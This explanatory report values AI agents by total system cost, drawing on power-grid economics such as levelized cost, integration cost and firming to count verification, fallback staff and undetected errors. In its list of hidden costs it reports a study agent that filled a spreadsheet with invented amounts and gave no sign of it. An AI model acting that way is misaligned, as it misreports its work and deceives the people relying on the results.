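# Valuing unreliable AI agents by system cost instead of per-task price

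## What a per-task price leaves out

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a spreadsheet, to carry out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. Each attempt incurs model and software charges, and this per-task price is often a small fraction of what a person would charge for the same job. But some attempts fail, and the price leaves out the work people must do to notice the failure, repair it and keep the work moving. Electricity planners faced a similar problem with wind and solar plants, which produce cheap power but not always when buyers need it. They began to compare plants by system cost, which includes the other spending needed to keep the grid's supply reliable. Counting the cost of handling an agent's failures in the same way can show how much the agent saves.

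An AI agent's per-task price can be far lower than a person's. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, gave 16 computer tasks to human freelancers and to AI agents. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o cost $0.94, or 96.2% less, and one running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 cost $2.39, or 90.4% less.

The tasks were familiar office work: matching invoices, checking attendance records, drafting a job description, and designing a company's landing page. For each task, the researchers hired three freelancers with relevant experience through Upwork and let them use any software, including AI tools. Four agents tried each task once. The researchers reported costs only for the two agents built on OpenHands, an open-source framework, and not for the two commercial products, ChatGPT Agent and Manus.

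Wang and colleagues measured quality with small programs that tested each piece of work at several checkpoints. People scored 84.6%, the $0.94 agent 34.5% and the $2.39 agent 50.3%. These scores must include partial credit, because the cheaper agent scored 34.4% on four data-analysis tasks it tried once each, and no whole number of successes out of four gives that figure. Across all tasks, the share it got right from end to end was therefore at most 34.5%, and probably lower. Wang and colleagues cautioned that people may still have to verify what agents produce, and neither agent's price includes this checking.

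Newer agents do much better than these two, so the scores are a poor guide to agents in late 2026, but other price comparisons count costs the same way. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) reported that leading models could complete tasks from 44 occupations roughly 100 times more cheaply than industry experts. OpenAI added that the figure covers only the models' running time and billing rates, and leaves out human oversight, repeated tries and the work of fitting a model into a workplace. It still expected that trying a model first would save money, at least on tasks where models are strong. That may well be right, since a factor of 100 leaves a lot of room for overhead. But much of the overhead is human hours, which have not become 100 times cheaper. At a wage of $50 an hour, six minutes of checking costs $5, more than twice what the more expensive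 of Wang and colleagues' two agents cost per attempt.

### One claim, from attempt to acceptance

Suppose a washing machine floods a kitchen, and the owner sends the insurer photographs and three scanned repair bills. The insurer's agent reads the policy, adds up the bills, subtracts the deductible, and proposes a payment of $1,840. The attempt costs the insurer $2, and it would have cost about the same if the agent had got stuck on the last bill.

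Before the insurer pays, a claims examiner opens the bills and redoes the sum. This is verification, which means finding out whether a finished piece of work is good enough to use. The examiner finds that the agent read $680 as $860, lowers the payment to $1,660, and approves it. The insurer has an accepted result only after this approval. Canale (2026) makes the same distinction in *The Last Human Gate*, where an agent whose draft someone must redo has given assistance, while a system that completes an accepted review has performed the task.

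Oversight is the broader term for all human work spent watching, checking, correcting and stopping agents. It includes the examiner's ten minutes and the afternoon a manager spends working out why the agent keeps misreading one plumber's invoices. The insurer also needs fallback staffing, which means people available to process claims when the agent fails or stops. The system cost is the sum of oversight, fallback staffing, the agent's charges and the losses from undetected mistakes. It covers everything the insurer spends to get the required claims settled to the required standard.

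That leaves reliability, meaning how often the work meets a standard the insurer set beforehand. The number depends heavily on what counts as one piece of work. Canale had three AI models review 300 invented company projects at a series of checkpoints, such as security, contracts and budget. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 94.98% of individual checkpoints but passed every checkpoint in only 76.92% of projects. For DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, the figures were 74.18% and 24.67%. A flood claim is also a chain of steps, so an insurer told that an agent is "95% reliable" should ask whether that means steps or whole claims. Real claims may also be harder than Canale's projects, since the models received their facts in structured form, and an ordinary rule-following program given the same facts passed every checkpoint.

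Who applies the standard matters just as much. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, looked at agent-written code changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. An insurer that counts every claim with a completed form as a success could overcount its successes in the same way.

### Six costs outside the price

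The $2 buys one attempt. The costs it leaves out arise in roughly this order:

1. Failed attempts cost as much as good ones, or nearly. If the agent stops halfway, or the examiner throws its proposal away, the insurer has still paid and must pay again for a second try.
2. Checking takes a person's time on the good results as well as the bad, because nobody knows beforehand which are which. Among Wang and colleagues' freelancers, those who handed whole tasks to AI tools worked 17.7% slower than those who used none, partly because they had to verify and debug the output.
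3. Then comes correction. A misread bill takes a minute to fix. A claim that the agent assessed under the wrong policy has to go back to the start, and the insurer pays the full human cost of that claim on top of the agent's charge.
4. Standby staff draw wages on days when nothing fails. They also lose skills they stop using. In the theoretical model of *The Institutional Window* (2026), people must handle some share of cases themselves to keep their skill steady, and the share rises as the AI gets more reliable, because a reliable AI gives them fewer failures to learn from.
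5. Monitoring belongs to no single claim. Someone has to track the agent's error rate, update its instructions when policies change, and stop it if it starts paying everyone twice.
6. Last come escaped errors, wrong results that the insurer uses because nobody caught them. One of the agents in Wang and colleagues' experiment could not read a set of scanned bills, so it filled a spreadsheet with plausible invented amounts and gave no sign of having done so.

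Cutting one of these costs can raise another. An insurer that checks fewer claims spends less on examiners but more on undetected errors, so its total cost may not fall. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the choice between a person and an agent, and includes the risks of unreliable work, broken rules and a damaged reputation in the agent's cost. In the model, an agent can have a lower nominal cost than a person but be more expensive once those risks are included. The result is theoretical and doesn't show how often this happens in real firms.

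Canale's accounting shows that automating most cases may add human work even when no errors escape. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that an insurer's staff settle 100 claims in 50 hours. Eighty are easy and take 30 hours in total; the other 20 are hard and take an hour each. An agent now handles all the easy claims. People still handle the hard ones, but each takes 75 minutes instead of 60 because they first have to read what the agent tried, which brings the total for hard claims to 25 hours. Checking the 80 easy claims at 12 minutes each adds 16 hours, correcting eight of them adds four, and looking after the agent adds six. The total is 51 hours, one more than before, although the agent automated 80% of the claims. More favourable assumptions would give a saving, but one cannot tell from the 80% alone whether total hours will rise or fall, because the easy claims took only 60%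 of the hours to begin with.

Setting up the system also costs money, and for an older kind of AI this cost often determined whether automation was worthwhile. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* summarises a study of computer vision, software that interprets images. It was technically feasible to automate 80% of the vision tasks, but after counting the cost of adapting a system to each use, only 23% of them, measured by the wages paid for the work, were worth automating. In one example, a small bakery has five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, who spend about 6% of their work checking the quality of food. Automating those checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. Today's general-purpose agents probably need less adapting, so the 23% figure should not be applied to them, but a small firm still has fewer tasks over which to spread the set-up cost.

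### When the price itself is high

All of this assumes that the agent's own charges are small, which is not always true. In April 2026 Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, told Axios for *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) that his team's computing costs far exceeded the cost of its employees. The remark is weak evidence that AI costs more than people, though news sites repeated it as such for days. Om.co's *With AI, Headline isn’t the story* (2026) pointed out that Catanzaro's team does research on advanced models, about the most compute-intensive work there is, and that a company using AI for payroll or customer support has a very different bill.

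Better evidence suggests that the price depends on how close the work is to the limit of what the agent can do. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses a METR chart that plots spending against the length of task an agent completes half the time, measured by how long a person would need. At its cheapest point, OpenAI's o3 model cost about $40 per hour of human-equivalent work. On the longest tasks it could manage, about an hour and a half, it cost $350 per hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer, and it still failed half of them. Ord, writing in December 2025, suspected that the price data for OpenAI's models were several times too high. The method may add to the error, since it divides a budget large enough for some very long tasks by the length of a middling one. Other models were far cheaper, and xAI's Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour at its cheapest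 point. A high price therefore seems to be the exception, but the price may not stay negligible for a firm that wants an agent for its hardest work.

Keith Lee, a professor of AI and finance, argued in an interview for *The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees* (Rogelberg, 2026) that a falling price would not be enough, because AI has to become "both cheaper and more predictable at scale."

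### Why a power grid is a useful comparison

A wind farm may produce the cheapest power in a region, but on a still evening other plants have to run in its place, and somebody has to pay to keep them ready. The usual measure, levelized cost, misses that expense because it divides a plant's lifetime cost by its lifetime output. Curcio's *Beyond the Grid* (2026) makes this kind of complaint about comparisons of power sources for data centres, and instead prices complete sites, including the charges for standby supply. Another approach is to price steady supply directly. *24/7 Renewables* (2026), from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), examines the economics of "firm" solar and wind, which means building more plants than average demand requires and adding batteries until the supply is smooth. In *24/7 Renewables?*, kclapp objects to the agency's definition of reliability. An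 insurer would face the same argument over claims handling, because the cost depends on how reliable the handling has to be. Like the wind farm, an agent needs other capacity behind its cheap output. But while a grid operator sees at once when a wind farm stops, an agent's failure can go unnoticed because a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one.

Parts of a system-cost method for agents already exist. *READY or Not* (2026) comes closest. It defines reliability for the agent and its human overseers together, under a stated oversight policy, and splits the expected operating cost into an agent part and a human part. Both parts depend on the policy, since stepping in takes a person's time and changes what the agent does next. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) treats human capacity as a queue. If an AI system's reliability drifts, so does the amount of work it must pass to people. When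 the long-run average of that work exceeds what the staff can handle, the backlog grows without limit, however cases are routed. METR (2026) has discussed scoring models by the value of their work minus what they spend. It has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as a dollar measure of how cost-effectively agents solve problems.

A per-task price seems to leave out capacity credit, which power planners use to measure how much fully dependable capacity an undependable source can replace with no loss of reliability. For an insurer, it would be the number of claims staff that a group of agents can replace without leaving more claims unsettled on a bad day. No published study appears to have applied capacity credit to AI agents, or to have combined it with the costs of checking, correction and error in one total. Any formula that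 does so is, for now, a new adaptation of the power-grid formulas and has not been tested on any firm's records.

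## How power economics came to value plants by system cost

For decades, a regulated American utility that wanted to build a power plant had to defend its choice to a public regulator, and both sides needed a simple number they could accept. They used the levelized cost of electricity, or LCOE, and discounted both the lifetime cost and the lifetime output. Discounting means that a dollar, or a unit of power, counts for less the further off it lies. In symbols:

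LCOE = Σ [C(t) ÷ (1 + r)^t] ÷ Σ [E(t) ÷ (1 + r)^t]

Here C(t) is everything the owner spends on the plant in year t, E(t) is the electricity it produces that year, r is the discount rate, and the sums run over the plant's life.

When output and running costs stay level, the calculation can be shortened to yearly cost divided by yearly output. The yearly cost is the running cost plus the construction cost, spread over equal yearly payments as with a mortgage. In a wind farm example from the investment bank Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), one megawatt of turbines costs $1.9 million to build. Over 30 years at 7.7% interest, that comes to about $164,000 a year, and maintenance adds $24,500. The site is very windy, so the turbines produce 55% of what they would at full power around the clock, or 4,818 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. (One MWh is roughly a month's electricity for an American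 home.) Dividing the total yearly cost of $188,500 by 4,818 MWh gives about $39 per MWh. Lazard's fuller model, which also counts taxes and rising maintenance costs, gives $36.70.

On a site where the same turbines reach only 30%, the shortcut gives $72. A wind farm's LCOE therefore depends heavily on the local weather.

### Cheap power at the wrong hour

LCOE worked well enough while utilities compared plants that did the same job. Nuclear and coal plants both run for most of the year, so their output is worth about the same per MWh, and the plant with the lower LCOE is the better buy. Joskow argued that this comparison does not work for wind and solar plants, whose owners cannot choose when they run (*Comparing the Costs of Intermittent and Dispatchable Electricity Generating Technologies*, 2010 draft; shorter version in the *American Economic Review*, 2011). Demand changes through the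 day and storage is expensive, so the price of power varies enormously from hour to hour. An LCOE comparison treats every MWh as equally valuable.

Joskow invented two plants to show the effect. One is dispatchable, meaning the grid operator can turn it up or down. It has fixed costs of $300,000 a year per megawatt, costs $20 per MWh to run, and produces 7,884 MWh, which gives an LCOE of $58.10. The other is a wind plant with fixed costs of $150,000, no running cost and an output of 2,628 MWh. Its LCOE is $57.10, so it looks slightly cheaper.

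Joskow then added prices of $90 per MWh for the year's 3,000 peak hours and $40 for the other 5,760. The dispatchable plant runs through every peak hour and closes for maintenance when power is cheap. The wind plant's revenue depends on when the wind blows.

| Plant | Average price earned per MWh | Yearly revenue | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchable | $59.03 | $465,360 | $7,680 |
| Wind, all output off-peak | $40.00 | $105,120 | −$44,880 |
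| Wind, 500 MWh at peak | $49.51 | $130,120 | −$19,880 |
| Wind, all output at peak | $90.00 | $236,520 | $86,520 |

The wind plant has the same LCOE in all three cases. The last one is extreme, and Joskow thought it more plausible for solar than for wind, but it shows that LCOE can be wrong in either direction.

Joskow wanted investors and regulators to compare a plant's cost with what its output would earn. He applied the same reasoning to auctions. Many US states required utilities to buy renewable power, and some utilities chose the lowest price per MWh. Joskow proposed that developers instead sell their power at market prices and bid for the subsidy they needed on top. A developer whose plant generated power when it was most valuable could then win despite a higher LCOE.

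An insurer that picks the AI agent with the lowest per-task price is running the first kind of auction. It might end up with an agent that works well in quiet weeks but stalls after a storm, when claims surge and every examiner is already busy.

### Counting the cost to everyone else

Joskow's method treats badly timed power as worth less, while *System LCOE* (Ueckerdt, Hirth and colleagues, 2013) treats it as costing more. For each unit of wind or solar power, the paper's measure adds the cost of generating it to its integration cost, which is the extra cost that a variable source causes in the rest of the power system.

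The difficulty lies in the word "extra". Wind saves fuel, so the other plants nearly always spend less in total once wind arrives, even if they also run less efficiently. Ueckerdt and colleagues separate the two effects by looking at the other plants' cost per unit:

integration cost = (other plants' cost per MWh with wind − system's cost per MWh without wind) × MWh the other plants still supply

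Suppose a small grid needs 100 MWh a day, and without wind its plants supply that for $6,000, or $60 per MWh. Wind farms then take over 20 MWh, and the other plants supply the remaining 80 MWh for $5,200. That is $800 less in total, but the cost per MWh rises to $65 because the plants stand idle more often and still have to be paid for. The extra $5 on each of those 80 MWh is the integration cost, which totals $400, or $20 per MWh of wind. If the wind power costs $45 per MWh to generate, its system cost is $65 per MWh, more than the $60 the grid paid before. The grid now spends $5,200 on the other plants and $900 on wind, for a total of $6,100 a day, which is $100 more than without wind.

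This example uses averages, but System LCOE properly uses the cost of the next unit of wind, since the hundredth turbine may add far more to a grid's costs than the first. Ueckerdt and colleagues show that a grid should keep adding wind until wind's System LCOE equals the average cost of supplying everyone without wind. In a perfect market, comparing wind's generation cost with its market value, as Joskow proposed, leads to the same amount of wind.

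### Profile, balancing and grid costs

Ueckerdt and colleagues split integration cost into three parts. The largest is profile cost, which arises because the timing of wind and solar output doesn't follow demand. Even a perfect weather forecast a year ahead would not eliminate it.

Part of the system cost of wind and solar is backup. German demand peaks on winter evenings, when solar panels produce nothing, so no number of panels would let the country close the plants it needs at that hour. Those plants then run for fewer hours, which spreads their construction cost over fewer units of power. At high shares of wind or solar, some power is also wasted because output sometimes exceeds demand. If 20% of a new turbine's output is wasted, each useful unit costs 25% more.

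Backup was a minor cost in Ueckerdt and colleagues' model, although it gets most of the attention in public arguments. Its cost was low partly because they priced it at the construction cost of simple gas turbines, the cheapest plants to build. The loss of running hours was the largest cost when wind or solar supplied 10–20% of electricity. Waste began at a share of about 15% for solar and 25% for wind, and then grew quickly.

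Balancing cost comes from forecast errors. If the wind drops at noon instead of at three, as forecast, other plants must change their output at short notice, and some must be kept in reserve in case this happens. Ueckerdt and colleagues use earlier surveys to estimate this cost at €2 per MWh of wind when wind supplies 5% of electricity, rising to €4 at 30%.

Grid cost covers building new power lines to windy places and working around congested lines. Their sources implied grid costs of about €3.75 per MWh at wind shares of 15–20%, and €7.50 at about 40%.

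Both figures are averages over all the wind on the system. For the next unit of wind, balancing cost reached about €5 and grid cost about €13, while profile cost was about €30 at a 30% share. Together, the three reached €60 at a 40% share, as much as the wind power cost to generate. At very low shares the total was slightly negative, because the first few turbines replaced some other capacity.

These figures are Ueckerdt and colleagues' rough estimates for European grids that rely on coal, gas and nuclear plants. Their profile cost is probably too high, since the model had no batteries, flexible demand or long-distance lines, and a survey of about 30 studies put it at €15–25 at a 30% share. Generation costs have also changed since then, and IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs 2025* (2026) gives world averages of $33 per MWh for onshore wind and $44 for solar. The finding that costs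 rise with wind's share is probably more reliable than any of the amounts, and cheaper turbines make integration a larger part of the total cost.

### Two measures in use

The International Energy Agency (IEA), whose energy projections many governments use, values plants by value-adjusted LCOE. According to the IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026), this measure adjusts ordinary LCOE for the value of a plant's energy, capacity and flexibility. *SLCOE system based LCOE for comparing energy technologies in different systems* explains that the energy adjustment uses hourly wholesale prices, the capacity adjustment uses the plant's capacity credit as a share of its rated capacity, and the flexibility adjustment depends on how much of the year's electricity comes from renewables.

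In Joskow's hypothetical market, the energy adjustment alone is enough to make the off-peak wind plant more expensive than the dispatchable plant, though it starts out cheaper. Peak demand is twice the off-peak level, so the average MWh that customers buy costs about $65.50. The wind plant earns $25.50 per MWh less than that, and adding this shortfall raises its cost from $57.10 to $82.60. The dispatchable plant earns only $6.50 less, so its cost rises from $58.10 to about $64.50.

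The adjustment refers to an average system and, as the *SLCOE* paper points out, cannot capture the effect of how fast a technology expands. That effect is a large part of the problem for wind and solar. The underlying LCOE also remains sensitive to financing. For 2026 the IEA assumes a cost of capital of 4–7% for onshore wind and large solar plants, and 8–9% for nuclear, coal and gas. On the windy site described earlier, lowering the cost of capital from 7% to 4% would cut the LCOE from $37 to $28 for the same turbines.

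Lazard's firming cost is the price of adding enough dependable capacity to a wind or solar plant for its whole rated output to count towards a grid's reliability requirement. In PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States, solar has a capacity credit of 12%, so one kilowatt of panels needs another 0.88 kilowatts of dependable capacity. That capacity costs $5.50 per kilowatt per month, after subtracting what a new plant would earn from selling energy, or $58 a year for the 0.88 kilowatts. The panels produce 1.58 MWh a year, so firming adds $37 per MWh to an LCOE of $86, for a total of $123 per MWh.

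In Texas the solar power itself is cheaper, at $73, but firming adds $62, for a total of $135. Part of the gap is an accounting difference, because the Texas capacity price does not subtract energy earnings. Firming costs less for wind than for solar, at $16 in PJM and $36 in Texas. For comparison, Lazard puts power from new combined-cycle gas plants, which are efficient and run for long hours, at $51–129.

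Lazard's result covers the shortage of dependable capacity but leaves out forecast errors, new power lines and the lost running hours that mattered a lot in Ueckerdt and colleagues' model. It is not a total system cost, and Lazard does not present it as one.

A developer can also make a plant's output dependable by adding storage on site. In Abu Dhabi, the Al Dhafra project will combine 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with a very large battery to deliver a steady one gigawatt. PV Tech's *Solar PV and storage cost declines drive rapid fall in 'firm LCOE'* reports a cost of around $70 per MWh. This suggests that steady solar power need not be prohibitively expensive in a sunny desert, but the figure is a poor guide to costs in places with dark winters, such as Germany.

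### Who causes an integration cost?

Some engineers and economists doubt that anyone can assign integration costs to a single technology, and they have a good case. *System Integration Costs* (Ueckerdt and Hirth, 2021) collects several rival definitions. One counts any cost beyond that of delivering the same energy on a firm, fixed schedule, and another counts only the rise in the system's operating costs, which leaves out construction.

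The choice of benchmark can matter even more than the data. Lazard's formula compares a kilowatt of solar with a kilowatt of fully dependable capacity, which could produce several times as much electricity in a year. Another option is to compare it with a steady supply of the same yearly energy, which in PJM is 0.18 kilowatts around the clock. The panels, with their credit of 0.12, then fall short by only 0.06 kilowatts, and the firming cost drops from $37 to about $2.50 per MWh. Ueckerdt and colleagues describe such a steady supply as a common benchmark, and argue that no single benchmark suits every model.

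Conventional plants also impose costs on the system. PJM credits combined-cycle gas plants at 78% of their capacity and nuclear plants at 95%, because plants break down and gas supplies can fail in a cold spell. Lazard adds no firming cost to gas, but its own formula would add about $2 per MWh for a PJM gas plant that runs 90% of the time and $5.50 for one that runs 30%. These amounts are small compared with $37, but charging only the newer technology for firming biases the comparison against it.

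People also disagree over the word "backup". Adding a wind farm to a grid that can already meet demand does not require building another plant. The wind farm's "backup cost" is the cost of keeping old plants that the grid could have retired if wind were more dependable. This cost is real, and Ueckerdt and colleagues count it, but it is a missed saving rather than an added expense.

The integration cost of wind also changes over time. Soon after wind farms are built, the grid is still full of plants designed to run day and night, which are expensive to idle. Over the following decades, owners can replace them with plants that are cheap to idle, and the integration cost falls. One could attribute the early expense to the wind or, just as reasonably, to the old plants' inflexibility.

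The best reply is to compare the cost of the whole system with and without the new source, instead of dividing that cost among the sources. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year with neither wind nor solar, $95 million with wind, $96 million with solar and $94 million with both. Wind saves $5 million if it is added first but only $2 million if it is added second, so there is no single correct figure for wind's own saving. The planner can still see that having both is cheapest. Dividing the cost matters only when someone has to decide who pays. Joskow, for example, wanted wind and solar owners to pay for the backup and reserve services they use, so that they would build in better places.

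An insurer can use the same method by adding up the cost of handling a year's claims with the agent and without it, to the same standard of accuracy and speed. It then doesn't have to decide whether a standby examiner's wages count as a cost of the agent. Both totals should include the cost of errors, since people make mistakes too. The insurer should also say which year it means, because in the first year it pays for the agent plus a team still organised to work without one, so the agent looks worse than it may once the team has adapted.

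### Counterparts in AI work

Most of the power costs have some counterpart in a firm that uses agents, but the match is weakest on quality. A megawatt-hour from a wind farm is as good as one from a gas plant, and nobody has to inspect it before use. A claim settled by an agent may be wrong, so the insurer must pay to check it or accept the risk. Power economics therefore offers little help with the costs of verification and undetected errors, and a system cost for agents needs separate terms for them.

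| Cost in a power system | Nearest counterpart in AI work | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Levelized cost | Per-task price | Weak. LCOE is a cost per unit produced, while an agent's price is a cost per attempt. |
| Backup plants (profile cost) | Fallback staffing | Good, although idle people lose skills. |
| Fewer running hours for other plants (profile cost) | Staff on full wages who settle fewer claims | Fair. A firm can give people other work, which is harder to do with a power plant. |
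| Wasted surplus (profile cost) | Drafts that arrive faster than people can check them | Weak. A firm can pause the agent and save most of its charges, but a wind farm costs nearly as much when idle. |
| Forecast errors (balancing cost) | Correcting or redoing work when an agent unexpectedly fails | Fair, but only for failures that people notice. |
| New lines and congestion (grid cost) | Connecting the agent to the firm's records and software | Weak. Distance drives the cost of a power line, while set-up cost depends more on the state of the firm's own systems. |
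| Firming cost | Enough standby staff to meet a reliability target | Good in form but untested, because it requires a capacity credit for agents. |
| None | Verification | No match. |
| None | Losses from escaped errors | No match. |

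## The cost of one successful result

The simplest way to correct a per-task price is to divide it by the chance of success. If the insurer's agent costs $2 per claim and gets 80% of claims right, each correct claim costs an average of $2 ÷ 0.8 = $2.50. To see why, let P be the chance of success and N the expected number of attempts. The insurer always pays for a first attempt, and if that fails, it starts over and can expect to need N more. So N = 1 + (1 − P) × N, which gives N = 1/P.

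This correction can reverse a choice between two agents. An agent that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time costs $5 per success, while one that costs $3 and succeeds 90% of the time costs $3.33. The correction makes less difference to a comparison with people, at least on cheap tasks. Wang and colleagues' two agents cost $2.72 and $4.75 per success if their quality scores are used as P. Those scores include partial credit, so the true figures are higher. But the freelancers also made mistakes, and the same division raises their cost from $24.79 to $29.30.

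*DICOMPUTE* (2026), a proposal for running AI models on computers contributed by many owners, gives a fuller version of the formula. It adds up equipment, energy, network, operations, security, coordination and failure costs, and divides the total by the number of requests that the system accepts and completes correctly and on time. Suppose a firm sends 1,000 requests, the system accepts 950, and 80% of those come back correct and on time. The total cost is then divided by 760. A late answer counts as a failure, which would suit an insurer that must pay claims by a legal deadline.

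### A levelized cost for AI

Curcio (2025), in *Introducing LCOAI*, carried the power industry's measure over to AI more directly. The Levelized Cost of Artificial Intelligence is:

LCOAI = (set-up cost, spread over the system's life + running costs) ÷ number of valid inferences

Curcio compared two models that a firm rents from their makers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, with a Llama model that the firm runs itself. Setup costs $50,000 for a rented model and $200,000 for the self-run one. After that, each inference (one run of a model that produces an output, such as a chatbot's reply) costs 1 cent with GPT-4.1 and 0.48 cents with either of the other two.

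| LCOAI per 1,000 inferences | 1 million a year | 10 million a year | 50 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, rented | $60.00 | $15.00 | $11.00 |
| Claude Haiku, rented | $54.80 | $9.80 | $5.80 |
| Llama, self-run | $204.80 | $24.80 | $8.80 |

(Curcio lists $9.80 for Claude Haiku at 50 million, but the formula gives $5.80.) The measure clearly shows how set-up costs shrink with volume. Curcio concludes that running one's own model becomes worthwhile at roughly 30 to 40 million inferences a year, which is about right compared with GPT-4.1. On these numbers, it never becomes worthwhile compared with Claude Haiku, because the running costs are equal and the set-up cost of one's own model is four times as high.

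The weak point is the definition of "valid". Curcio counts an inference as valid if it reaches a user or a later step in the firm's work, and excludes only background traffic such as automatic health checks. A wrong answer therefore counts as much as a right one. Curcio admits this, and also that the measure leaves out any decline in a model's performance over time. The running costs include engineers, monitoring and audits, but exclude losses from errors and the people who check answers, redo them or stand by.

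In one of Curcio's comparisons, customer service staff cost $300 per 1,000 conversations and GPT-4.1 costs $15, an apparent saving of 95%. If the chatbot resolves only 60% of conversations (an invented figure) and staff handle the rest, the cost is $15 + 0.4 × $300 = $135, and the saving falls to 55%. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) adopts LCOAI and treats a lower value as better "for a given output quality". The measure is sound under that condition, but two systems seldom have the same output quality.

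### Longer tasks fail more often

A single success rate hides the effect of task length. METR's usual measure of an agent is its 50% time horizon, or T50, the length of task it completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple rule for what happens at other lengths:

P = 0.5^(t/T50)

Here t is the length of the task, measured like T50 in human working time. An agent with a T50 of five hours succeeds on 87% of one-hour tasks, 50% of five-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks. Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, which is why Ord calls T50 a half-life. The rule describes a constant hazard, meaning that the agent's chance of failing in the next minute of work doesn't depend on how much it has already done. Success rates would follow this rule if a task were a chain of small steps and failing any one of them ruined the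 whole task.

Under this rule, an agent that must succeed 99% of the time can take on only tasks about one-seventieth as long as its T50, or roughly four minutes for the five-hour agent. Ord tested the rule against METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From that, the rule predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15, which is close for such noisy data.

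Gus Hamilton then refitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. It adds a number, k, that lets the hazard change as the work goes on:

P = 0.5^((t/T50)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's rule. If k is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task proceeds. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, which persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that the hazard rate was probably not constant. AI models clustered around a k of 0.6, and people had a k of about 0.37.

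A falling hazard makes agents look better on long tasks and worse on short ones. On a ten-minute job, about as long as one of the insurer's claims, the five-hour agent fails 2.3% of the time under Ord's rule and 6.2% under Hamilton's with k at 0.7. We can't tell from the data how reliable agents are on short tasks. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but the 99% horizon it gives is 20 times as long.

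A cost model posted on a web forum in February 2026 calculated dollar costs under both rules. It assumed a T50 of five hours, a k of 0.7, a wage of $150 an hour, and an agent charge of $17.60 for each hour the task would take a person. It multiplied the charge for one attempt by 1/P. The results below exclude all checking costs.

| Task length | Success, constant hazard | Agent's cost ÷ person's | Success, falling hazard | Agent's cost ÷ person's |
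|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 87% | 0.13 | 80% | 0.15 |
| 8 hours | 33% | 0.36 | 38% | 0.31 |
| 16 hours | 11% | 1.08 | 21% | 0.56 |
| 24 hours | 4% | 3.27 | 13% | 0.94 |
| 40 hours | 0.4% | 30 | 5% | 2.29 |

A person's cost rises in proportion to the length of the task, but the agent's rises faster because longer attempts cost more and fail more often. The two costs are equal when the success rate P equals the agent's price divided by the person's, here $17.60 ÷ $150, or about 12%. P falls to that level at 15 hours under the constant hazard and at 25 hours under the falling one.

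The forum model also implies that lowering the agent's price helps less than lengthening its horizon (T50). Under a constant hazard, halving the price moves the break-even point from 15 hours to 20, while doubling the horizon moves it to 31.

The assumption that people always succeed biases the model against agents. The human testers in METR's data succeeded on only about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half.

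### When trying again does not help

The table depends on the firm being able to retry until the agent succeeds, which takes 1/P attempts on average. This holds only if each attempt has the same chance of success regardless of earlier failures, and if someone notices each failure.

Suppose two agents each correctly settle 50 of an insurer's 100 claims on the first try, at $2 per attempt. The first agent has a 50% chance of settling any claim on each attempt. A second round settles 25 more, a third about 12, and the insurer finishes all 100 for around $400, or $4 each, as the formula predicts. For the second agent, half the claims are for floods, which it always settles, and half are for fires, which it never settles. Retrying the fire claims never works. If the insurer gives up after five tries per claim, it has spent $600 to settle 50 claims, and people must still handle every fire claim.

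Telling these agents apart requires running each task more than once. The second agent is the better one if the insurer knows its weakness, because the insurer can send fire claims straight to people and each flood claim costs only $2.

Most real agents presumably fall somewhere between the two. An agent with a 90% chance of success on half its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half still has an average success rate of 50%. But the easy tasks take an average of 1.1 attempts each and the hard ones take 10, so the overall average is 5.6 attempts, compared with two if every task had a 50% chance.

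Variation in task difficulty casts some doubt on the more favourable half of the forum model's table. Ord noted in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce an apparently falling hazard even if the hazard were constant within each task. If that explains Hamilton's result, the 21% success rate on 16-hour tasks is an average over tasks with very different chances of success. As the easier ones get done, the hard ones make up more of what is left, so 1/P understates the number of attempts.

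A safer policy is to let the agent try once and give its failures to a person. This saves money whenever P exceeds the agent's price divided by the person's, the same threshold as before, and it doesn't require attempts to be independent. But it saves less than unlimited retries. For the 16-hour task under the falling hazard, one attempt costs $282, and a person does the work in the 79% of cases where the agent fails. The total is 0.91 times the cost of using a person from the start, compared with 0.56 under unlimited retries.

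Undetected errors are worse than failures the insurer notices. Dividing the price by P still gives the cost of a correct claim, but this leaves out any harm the wrong ones cause.

### The forum model with late-2026 figures

The model's five-hour horizon was accurate when it appeared. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. By November, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR had reported in an update that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

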